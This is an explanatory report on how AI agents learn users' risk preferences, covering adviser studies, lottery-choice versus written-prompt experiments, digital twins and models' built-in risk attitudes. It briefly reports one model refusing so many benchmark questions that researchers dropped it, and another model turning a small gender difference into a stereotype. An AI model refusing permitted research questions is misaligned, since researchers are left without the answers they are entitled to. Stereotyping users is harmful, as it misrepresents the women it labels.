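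Learning from use is also harder once an agent makes the bookings. A user who accepts a three-hour wait may like it or may not have bothered to change it. The agent will learn more if it sometimes offers two reasonable itineraries than if it treats every accepted booking as approval.

### What happens with investors

Many financial advisers already use a questionnaire to sort clients into classes such as "conservative" or "aggressive". Rules in Canada, the United States and the European Union require advisers to consider a client's tolerance for risk when recommending investments.

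*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) examined how closely the resulting portfolios matched the clients, using records on more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients from four large Canadian financial institutions. On average, the least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%.

Advisers know a client's stated risk tolerance when they recommend a portfolio, so some of the gap comes from the sorting itself. The gap is therefore not an independent test of the link between self-reports and real behaviour, even though that link looks strong.

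The sorting was also much less precise than those averages suggest. Risk tolerance, age, income, occupation, investment horizon, financial knowledge and other characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation in the share of risky assets, so risk tolerance alone can explain no more than that. Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), an investment firm's summary of the published version, gives 12%, based on 581,044 clients.

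Knowing who the adviser was raised the figure from 13% to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share of risky assets by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients. Similar clients might choose similar advisers, so Foerster and colleagues also looked at clients who had switched advisers. The adviser still mattered a great deal after they allowed for lasting differences between these clients.

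The best predictor of a client's portfolio was the adviser's own portfolio. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that most advisers invest their own money much as they advise clients to, trading often and buying expensive funds. Sales commissions are therefore unlikely to fully explain their advice. Many advisers seem to believe in what they recommend, whoever the client is.

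So the 13% reflects what advisers do with clients' answers more than how good the answers are. An agent with fixed classes would follow the answers exactly, even when they are poor. But if the developer gives the class to a language model and lets it choose the investments, the model's own tendency toward safer or riskier investments could replace the adviser's. The developer would need to check that users in different classes get different portfolios.

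### Using the answer as a starting estimate

A self-rating does not fit naturally into a preference model. The Bradley–Terry loss adds up how surprising each of the user's choices was, and a rating of 7 is not a choice between two options. A developer could convert the 7 into r = 0.36, simulate a hundred lottery choices by someone with that r, and fit the model to them. But the model's estimate of the user's attitude would then look more precise than it should, because all hundred choices were generated from her single rating.

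It is more honest to use the answer as a *prior*, an estimate that the system holds before it sees any choices. For a model with a single r, the developer would minimise

−Σ ln P(the option that the user chose) + (r − m)² / 2v

Here m is the average r among people who gave the same self-rating, and v is how much r varies among them. Before the user has made any choices, the best estimate is m. As the user makes more choices, the first part of the formula grows and the self-rating matters less.

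In the earlier example, shrinking Kate's lottery estimate of 1.1 towards the average of 0.5 gave an r of 0.65. Suppose she also answers 2 on the general risk question. In the German experiment, the correlation between self-ratings and switching points was about 0.23. If the lottery task there had a reliability of 0.25, as in Kate's example, the correlation between self-ratings and the attitude behind the lottery choices would be about 0.47. Kate's self-rating would then give m = 0.64, and combining it with her lottery choices would give an r of 0.74. She would value a coin toss between $100 and $10 at about $38, compared with $40 on the lottery evidence alone.

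Adding the self-rating lowers the expected error from 0.75 to 0.62, on a scale where giving everyone the population average has an error of 1. With the weaker relationship in Bagaïni and colleagues' data, the error falls only to 0.73. In both cases, the developer does better with both kinds of answer than with the lottery alone, provided that their errors are unrelated, so the extra question is worth asking.

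If a user skips the question, the developer could start from data about similar people, an option Clatterbuck and colleagues also consider. Dohmen and colleagues found that women rated their willingness to take risks about 0.6 points lower than men did. Ratings were also about 0.7 points lower for people 20 years older, and 0.3 points higher for people 10 centimetres taller. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite this work for the claim that tall people are more risk averse, which is the opposite of the finding. Together, gender, age and height explained only 12% of the variation in ratings.

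Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that such defaults would stereotype users. In the Bonn experiment, the gap between men and women in reported willingness to take risks also halved, and was no longer statistically significant, once the researchers controlled for whether people had been thinking of the good or the bad side of risk. If an agent were more cautious with women from the start, its caution might therefore reflect a difference in what people pictured when they read the question, rather than in their attitudes to risk.

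The developer can also put the self-rating in a language model's prompt. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an assistant that, given a user's preference for lower risk, asks whether she would like a longer layover with less chance of delay. The developer then doesn't have to choose a value of r, but the model has to infer what a 3 out of 10 means for a layover. It would have less to infer if the user wrote a sentence or two about what she wants to avoid.

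## What happened when AI agents were given choices or instructions

A few written sentences give a language model more information than a number does, but a user could also show it some of her lottery choices. Ellis and Huang compared written instructions with lottery choices. They recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed the results of 267, after excluding 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were uninformative.

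Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose for them, and they could look back at their choices while they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents'. Each set of 13 had two easy pairs, five hard ones, and six that tested for inconsistencies like the one Allais described.

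One agent received the 13 choices and another received the prompt. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously, because their bonus depended on one randomly chosen decision, and three times out of four an agent had made it. These are the shares of the new choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Information used | Choices matched |
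|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The user's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, with a fitted expected-utility model instead of an agent | 75% |

The three-point gap between the choices and the user's prompt is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it was in the same direction for all three kinds of question. Two choices from the hard or Allais-type pairs were enough to match the prompt, but two easy choices were not, presumably because nearly everyone answers the easy pairs the same way.

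Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. The prompts that Claude wrote support this, since they did better than people's own prompts and about as well as the choices. They were also over six times as long as people's prompts and used words such as "expected" and "value" much more often. But Claude wrote them from the 13 choices, so they summarize the choice data. They show that words can express this information, but not that users could have supplied it without making the choices first.

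The results also varied a lot between participants. The choices worked better for 46% of them and the prompt for 28%, and the rest were tied. Among people who showed none of the Allais-type patterns, the two agents did about equally well. Each extra pattern, up to four, lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the prompt and 2.6 points for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who showed the patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of them may have been careless, because someone who chose at random would show two of the four patterns on average.

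Ellis and Huang found similar main results when they repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 reached 71% with the prompts it wrote from people's choices, which was no better than with people's own prompts, but it reached 74% with Claude's prompts. A developer who wants to turn choices into a readable description therefore has to check the description's quality.

The two models also differed when they had both the choices and the prompt. These led to different predictions for about a quarter of the new pairs, and in those cases Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Each pair had only two options, so one of the two predictions had to be right, and Claude's overall match rates imply that the prediction based on the choices was right in about 57% of these cases. So Claude probably gave the prompt too much weight, at least for predicting what people would choose.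 But a user who has told her agent to be careful may want it to follow that instruction even when her choices suggest otherwise.

### How good is 74%?

An agent that knew nothing about the user matched 65% of her choices, and 13 answers raised this by only nine points, to 74%. But some of the remaining 26% must be noise in people's own choices, which no agent could predict.

Suppose that a user picks the option she really prefers with probability q. An agent that knew her preferences perfectly would match a share q of her choices. If she answered the same questions again, she would match her own earlier answers with probability

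q² + (1 − q)².

If q is 0.85, the perfect agent matches 85% of the user's choices, and the user makes the same choice again about 75% of the time. The 13 choices would then have added 9 of the 20 points available. If q is 0.95, they would have added 9 of 30. Ellis and Huang did not repeat any pair exactly, so we cannot tell from their data which value of q is closer to the truth.

Research on *digital twins*, language models set up to answer as a particular person would, has measured how consistent people are. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins built from a dataset with more than 500 answers per person. They predicted new answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers, which implies that people did so about 82% of the time. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the corresponding ratio for twins built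 from interviews is 0.83 on a general social survey but only 0.66 on economic games. Economic choices therefore seem harder to predict than survey answers, even after allowing for people's inconsistency.

These ratios can make a twin look closer to perfect than it is. In the example with q = 0.85, a perfect agent would score about 1.14 (0.85/0.745), because its answers contain no noise. Less encouragingly, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented, and that personal information made the twins only modestly more accurate than the same language model without it.

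### What this does to the case against lotteries

Ellis and Huang's expected-utility model had only 13 answers from each person, yet it did better than the prompt and no worse than a leading language model. A version based on prospect theory did about as well. These results are the best evidence against the view, argued by Clatterbuck and colleagues, that a finely adjusted model will fit the noise in lottery answers and then predict badly.

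The results count less against sorting users into a few classes. Two choices between two options can divide people into only four groups, and that was enough to match the prompt. The other 11 choices added about three points. Most of the useful information was therefore coarse, as Clatterbuck and colleagues might have expected, although it came from lotteries rather than self-reports.

The experiment does not refute their claim that self-reports are more reliable than lottery choices, because nobody in it was represented by a 0–10 rating. A prompt about lotteries, written just after choosing between lotteries, is a very different kind of self-report. The general risk question would probably predict these lottery choices less well than the prompt did, since it correlates only weakly with lottery choices in other studies. But it might still be a better guide to how early someone wants to leave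 for the airport.

The experiment also provides little evidence about hypothetical questions, because the choices had real, if small, stakes. And it tested only whether people's lottery choices predict their other lottery choices in the same half-hour session. If Kate makes the arithmetic mistakes that Oprea describes, she will make them in both sets of choices, and an agent that copies them will get a higher match rate without serving her any better.

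### Simulated users and invented personas

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users so that what an agent learned could be checked against the users' true preferences, which are unknown for real people. Each simulated user divided budgets between two assets that were equally likely to be the one that paid out. The researchers showed up to 125 of these decisions to GPT-5, Gemini or Claude, and asked for recommendations on 25 new budgets.

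They gave each user a coefficient of relative risk aversion and a degree of *disappointment aversion*, β, which sets the weight on the better outcome at

1 / (2 + β).

At β = 0, both outcomes have a weight of one half, as in expected utility. At β = 0.9, the better outcome has a weight of 0.34. For an even bet, this has the same effect as reducing the better outcome's probability in Buchak's theory.

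For a fairly typical user, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the best allocation after five decisions, and another 120 decisions did not improve them. It learned risk aversion reasonably well but hardly learned disappointment aversion, treating the user as an expected-utility maximiser. Claude learned both, as did three standard machine-learning methods. The simulated users never made mistakes, so GPT-5's failure came from how it learned, not from noisy data. After seeing one decision, GPT-5 often put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset, which is plainly worse than favouring the cheaper one because both are equally likely to pay.

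Smaller models may learn nothing from examples in a prompt. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, showing two small open models up to 40 of a simulated user's choices did not improve their predictions of that user's other choices. It worked much better to train models to make the chosen option more probable and the rejected one less probable. After this training, six small models picked the simulated user's option between 85% and 98% of the time. But the training data were financial lotteries, and when the researchers gave the models a questionnaire about several areas of life, the training had mostly changed their answers about financial risk. What language models learn from lotteries may carry over poorly to other areas, as people's lottery scores do.

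A developer who has no record of a user's choices could ask the model to guess the user's attitude to risk from a description. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this on two small models with 400 invented people. They regard the simplest tasks as a success because the models rated women and older people as more risk averse, in line with earlier research. But one of the models called 94.5% of the women risk averse and only 24.5% of the men. In the German survey, women rated their willingness to take risks an average of 0.6 points lower than men did on the 0–10 scale. The model had turned a small average difference into a stereotype, and because the people were invented, nobody could check whether its guesses about them were right.

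When the same models had to choose between a lottery and a series of sure amounts on behalf of each person, the differences almost vanished. Liu and colleagues estimated a curvature for gains of 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. A model can therefore label someone as cautious without choosing cautiously for her. Simulated answers can also be wrong on average. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's imitations of people in Sydney, Hong Kong and Dhaka were more risk averse than the real people.

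Other models overreact to a label. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a game in which players race to develop AI and can play safely or unsafely. Among 341 people, scores on a paid risk task were almost uncorrelated with how they then played (−0.015). For language models, changing the description in the prompt from the least to the most risk-loving of six levels raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a developer tells an agent that its user belongs to the "additional risk love" class, the agent may take far more risk than people in that class do.

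Financial advice shows a similar pattern. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models based their recommended investments mostly on the client's stated risk tolerance and gave little weight to age, income or how soon the client would need the money. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to the client's stated attitude to risk as human advice was. The Canadian advisers described earlier had the opposite fault, since clients' answers explained very little of the advice they received. But an agent that closely follows a noisy answer will carry the error into the portfolio it recommends.

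### The attitude a model starts with

An agent already has its own tendency to seek or avoid risk, whatever the user provides. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which Clatterbuck co-wrote, measured this tendency in nine language models. In the basic task, the model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. A risk-neutral model takes a sure 10 tokens but not a sure 9, so its certainty equivalent in this task is about 9.5.

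OpenAI's models have moved towards that figure, from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Most of the other recent models are also close to risk neutral when they choose for themselves, but some are more cautious when the tokens belong to a person:

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 |
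| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

AI agents can also become more risk averse as the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues offered bets that paid 50% or 150% of an average amount, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average payoff for certainty when the average was $10 and 24% when it was $10 million. Under the usual utility function, its coefficient of relative risk aversion rose from about 0.7 to 1.9. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at $10 million. A developer who tests an agent only with small sums could therefore underestimate how cautiously it would handle a pension.

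Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception to the trend. It was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, such as one about a teachers' pension fund, where it argued that a shortfall would hurt people who could not recover from it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse about the pension fund, but in the other scenarios they mostly chose the option with the higher average. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many of the questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

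Opus 5 also gave the least stable answers of the four models in the paper's stability table. The table shows how much each model's answers varied, so larger numbers mean less stability, although one sentence in the text says the reverse. Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, while those of the other three models barely changed. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these three are stable because they just pick the option with the higher average payoff. If so, their stability doesn't show that they would represent a cautious user well.

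All 12 models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) were risk averse. This can be reconciled with the trend, because several of the models were older and all of them had to answer without reasoning first. The questions were also about investment portfolios, the one realistic scenario in which even the mostly risk-neutral models in the other study became cautious. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's default attitude to risk depends on the question and on how long the model can think.

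A model's default attitude to risk also depends on its training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk averse, and that the effect persisted when a prompt told them to enjoy risk. A user's instructions may therefore have to overcome a tendency that the developer did not intend.

All this matters most when the agent knows little about its user. In the earlier example, Kate's lottery answers had a reliability of 0.25, and shrinking her r of 1.1 towards the population average gave 0.65. If the agent instead shrinks it towards risk neutrality (r = 0), it gets 0.25 × 1.1, or about 0.28. It would then value a coin toss between $100 and $10 at $49 for her, rather than the better estimate of $40.

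The wrong starting point adds more error than the noise does. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in that example, starting everyone at zero raises the expected error from 0.75 to about 2.3, where treating everyone as average gives an error of 1. Language models do not follow this formula exactly, but a risk-neutral model given two vague sentences about its user has much the same problem. A developer could state the average person's attitude in the prompt, or train it into the model. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched them closely.

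### Can users tell which agent represents them?

Ellis and Huang tested whether people can judge which agent suits them, as users would need to do if they were to try different agents and keep the one they like. Before the new lotteries, people were asked whether the agent given their choices or the one given their prompt should decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that went on to match them better, which is not significantly different from chance.

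This result somewhat understates how well participants judged the agents. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 new pairs, so which one did better depended largely on luck. Even a participant who knew which agent better reflected her attitude to risk would often have seemed to choose wrongly. But luck does not explain the averages. People who picked the agent given the prompt expected it to do better, and as a group they were wrong. People who picked the agent given their choices were right on average, but greatly overestimated its advantage.

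In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a language model acting as a financial adviser usually learned an investor's preferences about as well as a human expert. When it got them wrong, it steered people towards unsuitable investments. Personalised advice led to better decisions, but participants could not tell it apart from advice that ignored their preferences. They also trusted an adviser with an extroverted manner more than one with a conscientious manner, although the extroverted adviser's advice was worse.

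Helping to build the agent may make people trust it even more. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK on agents that would represent their views about household energy. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own, and revised the description if the answers differed a lot. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

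On new questions, however, the agents ranged from nearly always agreeing with their owners to nearly always disagreeing. They never chose "neither", though some owners did. One question was about slowing electric car charging when renewable supply is low. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on this, the agent supported the idea and the owner opposed it. The owners worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents mostly discussed the benefits to the grid.

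Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen their agents succeed on questions they had just helped to correct, and never saw the results of the later test. Some had also changed their minds to agree with the agent, so a close match did not always mean the agent had learned what they wanted. The study was small and did not concern risk, but an agent that asks "Is this layover too long?" and adjusts until the user is satisfied could have the same effect.

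A developer could show each user how well her agent predicts choices it has not seen. This would reveal a badly wrong agent, but it would rarely show which of two reasonable agents is better. For example, the three-percentage-point advantage that Ellis and Huang found amounts to less than half a choice out of 13.
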